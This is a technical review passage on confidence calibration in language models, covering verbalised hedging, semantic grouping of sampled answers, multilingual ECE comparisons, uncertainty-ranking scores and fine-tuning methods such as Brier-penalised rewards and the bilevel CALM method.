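Some recent methods, like the earlier one for BlenderBot, estimate confidence and put it into words in separate steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to give a numerical confidence for each sentence, then have another model turn the numbers into hedges that suit the reader and the topic. The training rewards accuracy, confidence that matches accuracy, and faithfulness, to avoid improving one at the expense of the others. Human raters preferred the resulting wording to that of the strongest alternative in 96 per cent of comparisons on average, although this does not show that the wording is calibrated.

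*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also rewrites finished answers. It takes its hedges from a list that gives each phrase a distribution of perceived confidence, estimated by several language models, instead of a single number. The distribution allows for differences between readers, since one may take "likely" to mean 60 per cent and another 85. BlenderBot's three control tokens had no such scale, so it was unclear how often a "confident" answer should be right.

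### Conversation without an answer key

All the accuracy figures above come from questions with a known answer. The studies are of little help when people ask chatbots for advice, opinions or company. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that their games leave out changes of topic, misunderstandings and mixed intentions. MTCal assigns a single confidence score to a whole reply, which is of limited use if one of the reply's five claims is false.

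Expressed confidence may be least stable on open-ended questions. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), the confidence of three models hardly changed over several turns on factual questions. It changed most on open-ended questions, rising in some cases and falling in others. These questions have no right answer to compare the confidence with, so there is no way to tell which changes made calibration worse.

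Measuring faithfulness needs no answer key, but its estimate of internal confidence assumes that varied responses are a sign of doubt. If someone asks what to cook, a chatbot might suggest risotto, then 20 other dishes in 20 further attempts. None of those responses supports or contradicts the risotto suggestion. *MetaFaith* bases internal confidence on how many responses support a claim, so its estimate would be close to 0. Liu and Cohan count only contradictions, so theirs would be 1. The suggestion needs no hedge in either case. But the same reply may include claims that have a right answer, such as how long the rice takes to cook, and researchers could check the chatbot's confidence in those.

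## The same models tested with answer options and with free answers

A model's ECE on multiple-choice questions can differ from its ECE on free answers for reasons unrelated to the answer format. The questions may be harder, the marking may be stricter, or the researchers may have calculated confidence differently. Several studies reduce these differences by testing the same models on both kinds of task, or on the same questions in several answer styles, but none changes only the format.

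### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

When a model answers freely, the probability of one answer is split across wordings such as "Danube" and "It's the Danube". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (November 2025), researchers at Apple combine these wordings by sampling many answers to a question and grouping them by meaning. They treat each group's share of the samples as its probability. The largest group is the model's prediction, and that group's probability is the model's confidence.

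Suppose a model answers "Which river flows through Vienna?" ten times:

| Meaning | Wordings | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | "Danube" (3), "It's the Danube" (2), "Vienna lies on the Danube" (1) | 6 | 0.6 |
| Rhine | "The Rhine" (2), "Rhine" (1) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Inn | "The Inn" (1) | 1 | 0.1 |

The model's confidence in "Danube" is 0.6, although no single wording makes up more than 0.3 of the answers. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions where the largest group of answers with the same meaning has a share of 0.6, that group is right 60 per cent of the time.

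Ten samples are enough for an illustration but not for a measurement. If two meanings are equally likely, the larger group in ten samples averages a share of 0.62, so a calibrated model would look overconfident by 12 points. With 50 samples, which the researchers used, the average is 0.56. For most questions without a numerical answer, they had another language model group the answers, so its mistakes also affect the results.

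### Why next-token training might calibrate meanings

Nothing in ordinary training mentions groups of answers. The researchers' explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by 0.64, then rescaling all answers to add up to one, lowers the group's share to 0.6. The average loss changes by

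0.6 × log(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.3/0.4) = −0.023

The model therefore predicts the reference answers better after the correction. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based only on the confidence, can lower its loss.

The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that training on vast amounts of text removes any error the model can easily correct. This error may not be easy to correct, because to make "Danube" answers less likely, the model must adjust its first token, which may be "The" or "It's", before it has named a river. It can do so only if its internal state already indicates how likely it is to end up at "Danube". The researchers prove that the adjustment needs little extra computation if the model has such estimates throughout the answer, but they do not prove that the model learns to make it during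 training.

They tested the idea on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with base versions of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small set of added weights to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own final answers would be distributed. Calibration error was generally low where this prediction worked and high where it failed. It failed when the models reasoned step by step, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. The test needs no answer key, but they tried it on only one model family and one dataset.

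The same reasoning may explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were so overconfident. Developers often keep training classifiers after the loss on new data starts to rise, because accuracy can still improve, whereas developers of language models usually stop before that point.

### Model size, answer style and post-training

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Every prompt included five worked examples. The table shows the usual pattern.

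| Model | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning (maths only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated | Well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

The study's cleanest comparison is between answers given as a phrase and answers given as a sentence, because the model and the questions stay the same. Base models were well calibrated in both forms, which supports the view that grouping answers by meaning removes the effect of wording. The study did not test answer options, which the researchers regard as a special case that others have already examined.

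Among base models that gave free answers without reasoning, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found that larger models were better calibrated on lettered options. Small models may be poor at matching an answer to its letter, which free answers do not require. But the two studies used different models, questions and measures of confidence, so the answer format may not explain the different results.

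Post-training often made models overconfident, as it did with GPT-4's option letters. To separate the effects of its stages, the researchers compared the base version of Mistral-7B with one fine-tuned on example responses and one fine-tuned the same way and then trained with DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

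However, one family of models is weak evidence, and some results with answer options are harder to reconcile with it. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example responses was enough to raise ECE on multilingual multiple-choice questions. The theory predicts calibration only on the kind of text a model was trained on, and a collection of requests and responses may be too different from exam questions for calibration to carry over.

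### Why reasoning looks like underconfidence

When base models reasoned step by step, their most common answer to a maths problem was nearly always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 problems ten times, and on every problem six attempts reach the right answer while the other four each reach a different wrong one. The most common answer is right on all 100 problems but makes up only 60% of the samples, so if that share is taken as the model's confidence, the model is underconfident by 40 percentage points.

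But a single attempt at any of these problems is right 60 per cent of the time, so 0.6 is the right confidence for a user who sees only one reply. It is too low only for the answer chosen by vote. A confidence of 1.0 would suit a program that samples ten answers and reports the most common one, but it would mislead a user who sees a single reply.

Grouping by meaning also works less well when a question has several right answers, such as what to cook, because varied samples then don't show that the model is unsure. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that as the number of correct answers rose, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy went up while its confidence went down by most of the measures tested. Summaries have the same problem. Translations of one sentence should share a meaning, but someone would have to decide how much difference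 in tone or emphasis puts two translations in separate groups.

### One multilingual model in both formats

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares languages and also tests one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with both answer options and free answers. MMMLU is a translated version of the MMLU exam questions, MKQA contains factual questions with free answers, and MGSM contains maths problems solved in writing. The table gives ECE in per cent.

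| Test | Confidence from | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (options) | Probability of the letter | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| MKQA (free answers) | Average token probability | 13.5 | 33.9 |
| | Lead over the second most probable token | 10.6 | 34.8 |
| | P(True) | 19.2 | 31.7 |
| | Stated number | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| MGSM (written solutions) | Average token probability | 18.9 | 42.9 |
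| | Lead over the second most probable token | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| | P(True) | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| | Stated number | 12.8 | 23.8 |

English has a lower ECE than the other languages in every row. That comparison is fairly sound, because each row uses one format and one measure. Comparing rows is much riskier, because the letter probability has no exact counterpart in free text, the questions differ between rows, and the averages cover 14 other languages for MMMLU, six for MKQA and seven for MGSM.

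The direction of the error can also change between the two formats. On the Japanese multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 averaged 24 per cent confidence and 43 per cent accuracy, so it was underconfident. On the Japanese MKQA questions, its accuracy was only 18 per cent and the ECE of its average token probability was 45 per cent. This error must come mostly from overconfidence, because confidence cannot be 45 points below an accuracy of 18 per cent.

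The scoring method affects calibration about as much as the format does, even when the answer options are kept. Zhou and colleagues repeated the MMMLU test with two other scoring methods. In English, ECE was 20.1 per cent when they compared the probabilities of the full option texts, and 6.7 per cent when the model generated a short answer and they read the letter from it. These two tests used only 200 questions per language, and accuracy was about 40 per cent instead of 61, so the scoring method does not account for the whole difference.

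The multiple-choice figures also have problems. Llama 3's average confidence was 0.24 in Japanese and 0.23 in Chinese, below the 0.25 minimum for the highest of four probabilities that add up to one. The probabilities must therefore have covered other tokens as well as the four letters, which makes a model look less confident. Some of the ECE values are also too high to have been calculated in the standard way, because ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score for the same predictions. For Mistral in Bengali, the published Brier score of 0.117 limits ECE to 34 per cent, but the paper reports 49.7 per cent. Giving full and nearly empty bins equal weight could produce such a figure.

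### Reading confidence from earlier layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in this version of Llama 3, and normally only the last one supplies the next-token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues also applied the model's output step to the earlier layers and recorded how much probability each layer assigned to the model's final answer. Calibration on multiple-choice questions was best at the last layer in English, but a few layers earlier in most other languages. The researchers suspect that training mainly on English shapes the last layer most strongly.

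The paper's method, LACE, uses labelled questions in each language to find the layers with a lower ECE than the final layer, then averages those layers' probabilities. On new MMMLU questions, this lowered Llama 3's average ECE from 22.4 to 6.0 per cent, while temperature scaling with one temperature for all languages raised it to 23.4. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better with LACE, and AUROC rose from 64 to 73 per cent.

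The method carried over only partly to free answers. Average ECE fell from 35.5 to 19.1 per cent on MGSM and from 24.4 to 20.8 per cent on MKQA. In English, however, it rose from 14.8 to 18.1 per cent on MGSM and from 15.5 to 18.2 per cent on MKQA. These tests had 100 examples per language, split between choosing the layers and measuring the result, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

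### Similar accuracy, but calibration measured only with options

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing only the answer format. They asked models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The models answered each question once with a free answer and once by selecting an option. The table shows results for five of the models, in per cent.

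| Model | Accuracy, written answers | Accuracy, options | ECE, options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.7 | 94.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3 | 95.7 | 12.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 92.1 | 93.7 | 19.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.6 | 72.5 | 23.8 |

Accuracy was nearly the same in both formats, but the prompts for written answers also listed the options and asked for only the final answer. The models were choosing from a list both times, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate they would be with unrestricted answers.

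The researchers measured calibration only with answer options, not for the written answers that a doctor would read. Calibration cannot be inferred from accuracy, since two versions of Llama in the table had almost equal accuracy but ECEs of 3.9 and 12.3 per cent. The models always gave their most probable answer, so the study has no repeated samples from which to estimate confidence. The researchers also left three DeepSeek models out of the calibration test because these models have to write out their reasoning before they answer.

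Saukkoriipi and colleagues calculated confidence by averaging each option's log-probability over its tokens, then applying a softmax to the averages. Suppose the right answer is one token with a probability of 0.95, and the only other option is four tokens long with a total probability of 0.01. The longer option has a geometric mean probability of 0.32 per token, so confidence in the right answer is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.32), or 0.75. With total probabilities it would be 0.99. The averaging may partly explain why Llama-3.1-70B and MedGemma-27B were underconfident on average.

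### Which uncertainty scores work on which task

The broadest comparison covers translation and summarisation as well as questions. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, applied the same set of uncertainty scores to the base models Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on seven datasets. They measured how well each score picks out poor outputs to withhold, using the prediction rejection ratio (PRR):

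PRR = (area for the score − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order)

The areas are those under selective-generation curves. As before, a PRR of 1 is perfect and a PRR of 0 is random. The table shows Stable LM's results on questions. The questions in CoQA are part of a conversation about a passage.

| Score | MMLU (options) | TriviaQA | CoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
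| Sequence likelihood | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| P(True) | −0.29 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.29 |

Agreement here is the average similarity between pairs of sampled answers, as scored by a model that estimates whether one text implies the other. It performed best on both sets of short free answers, while sequence likelihood performed best on multiple-choice questions. That makes sense because sampling single-letter answers gives only a rough estimate of probabilities that the researchers can read directly.

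Stated confidence showed the opposite pattern. Among instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o-mini, it was the best-performing confidence score on MMLU, but agreement clearly beat it on TriviaQA and CoQA. How researchers ask for it may also matter. *CritiCal* (2025) found that asking a model how confident it was in its answer gave a lower ECE on multiple-choice questions than asking how uncertain it was about the problem as a whole, while the reverse was true on open questions.

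For summaries, scores that compare several samples did best, and most scores based on token probabilities were no better than a random order. The exception was van der Poel and colleagues' score, which subtracts the probability a word would have without the article. It did far better than any other score when ROUGE-L measured quality, but not when AlignScore was used.

No method was clearly best for translation under COMET. Simple token probabilities were best for Mistral, and a method that combines these probabilities with the similarity between samples was best for Stable LM. Under AlignScore, scores based on agreement performed best. This may be partly due to shared errors, because AlignScore and the agreement scores both rely on models that judge whether one text supports another.

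Output length may matter more than the type of task. Across all the datasets, sequence likelihood had a PRR of 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 for those longer than 210. The PRR for agreement barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63. But the shortest outputs are mostly option letters and the longest are mostly summaries and maths solutions, so the drop for sequence likelihood could be due to length, task type or both.

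Marking rules also differ between tasks. With free answers, though not with option letters, the choice of rule can change a calibration result even if the model stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), average accuracy fell from 49.3 to 38.7 per cent when free answers had to match a listed answer exactly. If the model's answers and confidence stay the same, a drop of that size makes it look 10.6 points more overconfident.

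### From a ranking to a calibrated score

The score that works best for deciding which outputs to withhold may still be badly calibrated. In a test of Llama-3.2-1B in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the score that ranked answers best had an AUROC of 79.6 per cent and an ECE of 29.3. Another score ranked answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 45.0, but had a lower ECE of 15.7. PRR remains the main measure in newer work, such as *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which covers a similar mix of tasks.

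Vashurin and colleagues offer a way to calibrate confidence for translations and summaries. They fit a curve on held-out examples that converts an uncertainty score into the average quality of outputs with that score. If translations with a given uncertainty score have an average AlignScore of 0.7, they get a confidence of 0.7. The curve always falls as uncertainty rises, so the outputs keep their ranking. This avoids deciding which translations are correct, but the 0.7 is an expected quality, not a 70 per cent chance of being right.

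The researchers fitted one curve to all the datasets, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out, as can errors across the turns of a conversation.

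## Fine-tuning language models for calibration

Researchers can train a model to state an accurate confidence or to produce better calibrated probabilities, instead of correcting its confidence afterwards with a temperature or a quality curve.

### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) made an early attempt in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow each answer with a confidence such as "61%". The training data was about 10,000 arithmetic problems, mostly addition and subtraction. The target confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 solved 30 per cent of three-digit subtractions, they labelled every answer to such a problem 30 per cent, whether it was right or wrong.

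They tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. Their main measure was the Brier score, which in symbols is

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time. If its confidence is always 0.6, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.24. If its confidence is 0.9 for the half of its answers that are right 90 per cent of the time and 0.3 for the half that are right 30 per cent of the time, its ECE is still zero but its Brier score falls to 0.15. The Brier score therefore also rewards a model for giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

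| Confidence from | Brier score, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Constant fitted to the training problems | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The probability of the answer did badly on questions with several right answers, which have to share the probability between them. A stated number avoids this problem. On multiplication and division, however, it was no better than a constant. (Another table in the paper gives 0.290 and 0.127 for what appears to be the same method, so the exact scores are uncertain.)

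Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's answers fixed, so they could not measure any loss of accuracy. They did not test multiple-choice questions, and they left chat and long answers to future work. They thought reinforcement learning would be a more principled way to train stated confidence, and later researchers used it.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs the model nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

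reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The expected penalty is 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q², which gives these results:

| Stated confidence | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If a model has a chance p of being right and states confidence q, its expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero when q = p, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right.

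With the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average. With the full reward, an honest answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average, or 0.49 in this example, and a deliberately wrong one scores 0. If the penalty were based on log loss instead, an honest answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right would score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

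Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and, in a separate run, on 15,000 maths problems. The model wrote its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, then its confidence. The table compares this method with training with the ordinary reward, and with using a second language model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right. All figures are percentages.

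| Training data | Method | Accuracy, same kind of task | ECE, same kind of task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| | Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| | Ordinary reward, second model | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 |
| | Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |
| Maths | Base model | 56.1 | 39 | 47.8 | 45 |
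| | Ordinary reward | 72.9 | 26 | 52.5 | 49 |
| | Ordinary reward, second model | 72.9 | 10 | 52.5 | 33 |
| | Reward with Brier penalty | 72.7 | 10 | 50.9 | 25 |
| | The same, after a warm-up | 72.2 | 8 | 43.8 | 18 |

The penalty reduced accuracy on the training task by less than one point. The warm-up, which first fine-tuned the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, reduced accuracy more. It gave the lowest ECE on other tasks, but accuracy on those tasks fell below the base model's.

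Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Removing the analysis raised ECE on HotpotQA only from 3 to 9 per cent, while adding an analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 37 to 34 per cent. The confidence was still of limited use for judging individual answers. The Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.24 the model would have scored by always stating its average accuracy.

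Both training sets consist of questions with free-form answers. The "other tasks" include two multiple-choice sets, CommonsenseQA and GPQA, but the reported averages combine them with free-form tasks, so it is unclear from the averages how well the training carried over to multiple-choice questions.

Damani and colleagues did not test translation, summarisation or dialogue, and their proof does not extend to graded quality. If the reward used a translation's quality on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of a right-or-wrong verdict, a model would maximise its expected reward by stating the expected quality as its confidence. That reward would equal the expected quality minus the variance in quality. A translation certain to score 0.70 would earn 0.70, while one equally likely to score 0.5 or 1.0 would earn only 0.69, despite its higher expected quality of 0.75. The reward could therefore teach a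 model to prefer safe wording over wording with higher expected quality. The proof would still apply if each translation were simply judged acceptable or not.

### Bilevel training

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, published in August 2026, introduces CALM, a method meant for models that preference training has made overconfident. CALM trains the model's own token probabilities instead of a stated confidence score.

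A temperature fitted on one kind of task can transfer badly to another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best temperature was 2.18 on multiple-choice questions but 0.53 on Alpaca's requests and responses. Using 0.53 on the multiple-choice questions sharpened probabilities that needed flattening and raised ECE from 17.8 to 25.1 per cent.

CALM replaces the single temperature with a multiplier d and an offset l for every token in the vocabulary:

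P(y | x) = exp(d_y z_y + l_y) / Σⱼ exp(d_j z_j + l_j)

where z_y is the logit of token y. Ordinary temperature scaling is the special case in which every d is 1/T and every l is zero. Unlike a temperature, the offsets can also correct a preference for particular tokens. If the letter A has a logit of 2.0 and B has 1.8, an offset of −0.5 for A puts B ahead.

The method is called bilevel because it places one optimisation problem inside another:

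- inner problem: for given values of d and l, find the model weights that best predict the correct tokens in the training examples
- outer problem: choose d and l to make the entropy of the predictions on held-out inputs as high as possible

The outer problem lowers confidence, and the inner one keeps the predictions from becoming uniform and useless. Entropy does not depend on the correct answers, so the held-out inputs need no labels, and the researchers expect this to make the result less specific to one dataset. But entropy also does not measure accuracy. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.9, raising the entropy moves its confidence towards 0.7, but nothing in the outer problem stops it from falling to 0.5.

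CALM runs 20 training steps on a copy of the model to estimate how far the current weights are from the inner solution, because solving the inner problem exactly after every change to d and l would be far too slow for a model with billions of weights. It then changes the weights, d and l together in a direction that raises entropy. If this step does not reduce the distance to the inner solution fast enough, CALM adds a correction towards that solution. A full run takes about two hours on one graphics processor, compared with less than a minute for temperature scaling.

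Solving the inner problem exactly could even cancel the effect of changing d. If the outer problem halved every d, a fully flexible model could double its logits and produce the same probabilities as before. CALM's effect presumably depends on keeping the inner training short and leaving the model's final layer, which produces the logits, unchanged.

### Results with answer options and free answers

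The researchers tested four preference-trained models. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and three other collections. "In domain" means training on similar multiple-choice questions, and "out of domain" means training on Alpaca. For open-ended answers, they trained the models on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA. The table gives ECE in per cent.

| Model | Options, untreated | Options, temperature, in domain | Options, CALM, in domain | Options, temperature, out of domain | Options, CALM, out of domain | Free answers, untreated | Free answers, CALM, out of domain |
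|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 2.2 | 17.5 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 14.2 | 11.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 25.3 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

Fitting a single temperature on labelled questions from the same domain as the test questions gave a lower ECE than CALM for every model. CALM's advantage in domain was that it raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

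CALM had the lower out-of-domain ECE for three of the four models. Because Alpaca consists of written responses, this is evidence that training on free text can improve calibration on answer options. The paper does not test whether training on answer options improves calibration on free text.

The improvement came with a loss of accuracy in two models. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 59.8 to 51.6 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 66.8 to 64.5. On five other benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 5.8 points. The other two models stayed within a point of their original accuracy on both tests.

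The largest gains are also the least certain. When the researchers repeated the out-of-domain training with three random seeds, Mistral-7B's ECE averaged 14.9 per cent (standard deviation 12.1), well above the 8.2 in the table. Llama-3.1-8B's averaged 11.0 per cent (standard deviation 8.5). The choice of learning rates may also have made the results look better than they should. The researchers chose each model's learning rates by lowest ECE, and the figures they list for that choice are identical to the test results. If they used the test questions to choose, CALM indirectly relied on the labels it was supposed to do without.

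They credit the bilevel structure for the gains, because adding entropy to the ordinary loss with a fixed weight left ECE higher for every model out of domain. But that simpler version also lacked separate adjustments for each token. When they gave CALM one multiplier and one offset for the whole vocabulary, Mistral-7B's ECE was 31.4 per cent and its accuracy 59.9 per cent. Most of this model's improvement in ECE, and its loss of accuracy, therefore came with the separate adjustments.

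For free-form answers, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 300 questions and measured confidence as the share of answers with the same meaning. Average ECE fell from 8.5 to 6.7 per cent, with almost no change for two of the models. These figures are not comparable with the ECE figures for answer options. The researchers report that accuracy stayed the same or improved. They did not include temperature scaling in this comparison, so it is unclear whether this simpler correction would have done as well. Their free-form tests covered only short factual answers, not translations, summaries or conversations.

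Label smoothing had helped during instruction tuning but failed badly here. Vicuna-7B's ECE reached 100 per cent, meaning it gave the same wrong answer every time it was asked a question. This does not contradict the earlier results, because this version set the amount of smoothing from the model's accuracy at each confidence level instead of using a fixed rate.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

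CALM's main competitor among training methods was calibration-aware fine-tuning, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* credits to Xiao and colleagues (2025). It adds a term to the training loss that, like MTCal's targets for chatbots, moves confidence towards the measured accuracy of a group of similar answers. In the comparison with CALM, the loss was

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × 0.001 × calibration loss

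On in-domain multiple-choice questions, this method raised accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points but left ECE at about 24 per cent for all four models. After training on Alpaca, ECE was between 17 and 20 per cent. Compared with no treatment, this was better for Mistral-7B, only slightly better for Llama-3.1-8B, and much worse for the other two. On free answers, average ECE rose from 8.5 to 11.1 per cent even with the best α for each model.

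These results are weak evidence against calibration-aware fine-tuning. Several of the researchers worked on both methods, but CALM was tuned more on the multiple-choice questions, with 12 combinations of settings per model out of domain. Calibration-aware fine-tuning used a fixed α of 0.5, which gave the calibration loss one thousandth the weight of the ordinary loss. Unless the calibration loss was very large, the model was mostly learning to answer questions, which can increase overconfidence.

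### Training models to sample from a given distribution

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* fine-tuned 12 models on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. The models learned to match the requested distribution, not to state their confidence more accurately.

One version of the training gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the valid outputs are 3, 12 and 15, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is a token. The first token should be "3" or "1", each with probability 0.5. After "1", the next token should be "2" with probability 0.6 or "5" with probability 0.4. The other version samples numbers from the distribution and trains the model on them with the ordinary loss.

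Both versions brought the models' samples much closer to the requested distributions, typically reducing the error by a factor of two to four, even for types of distribution not in the training data. The improvement also extended to choosing words at random. When asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3-14B chose Wednesday 80 per cent of the time before training. After training, its most common answer came up about 40 per cent of the time.

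The effect on multiple-choice questions was mixed. The researchers asked each model to write 1,000 medical questions with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters A to D. The table shows the share of outputs in a usable format and the share of usable questions whose correct letter would have to change to make the spread even.

| Model | Training | Usable questions (%) | Letters to change (%) |
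|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 100 | 28.4 |
| | Token probabilities | 100 | 18.4 |
| | Sampled numbers | 100 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | None | 100 | 28.4 |
| | Token probabilities | 64 | 31.5 |
| | Sampled numbers | 100 | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 100 | 16.6 |
| | Token probabilities | 21 | 6.1 |
| | Sampled numbers | 35 | 7.2 |

The models were tested on writing multiple-choice questions, not on answering them with suitable confidence. GPT-OSS-20B spread its correct answers more evenly, but most of its questions were no longer usable. Training on token probabilities reduced the share of usable questions for seven of the 12 models.

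The average score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also fell under strict marking, from 0.49 to 0.32 after training on token probabilities and to 0.41 after training on sampled numbers. The researchers suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models less likely to work through problems. Average scores on MMLU rose slightly.

The test closest to dialogue collected ten separate replies to each request, and the requests included real chatbot prompts. A score that combines the variety and quality of the replies rose for eight of the 12 models. GPT-OSS-20B's replies became more varied, but its score fell from 3.8 to 2.2. The researchers did not test translation or summarisation.

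More variety is useful when someone asks for a random city, but not when they ask for the capital of France. The tests of general ability used only each model's most probable output, so they cannot show whether the training also made wrong answers to factual questions more likely when a chatbot samples its replies. However, most of the models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, which is evidence against a general flattening of their probabilities.
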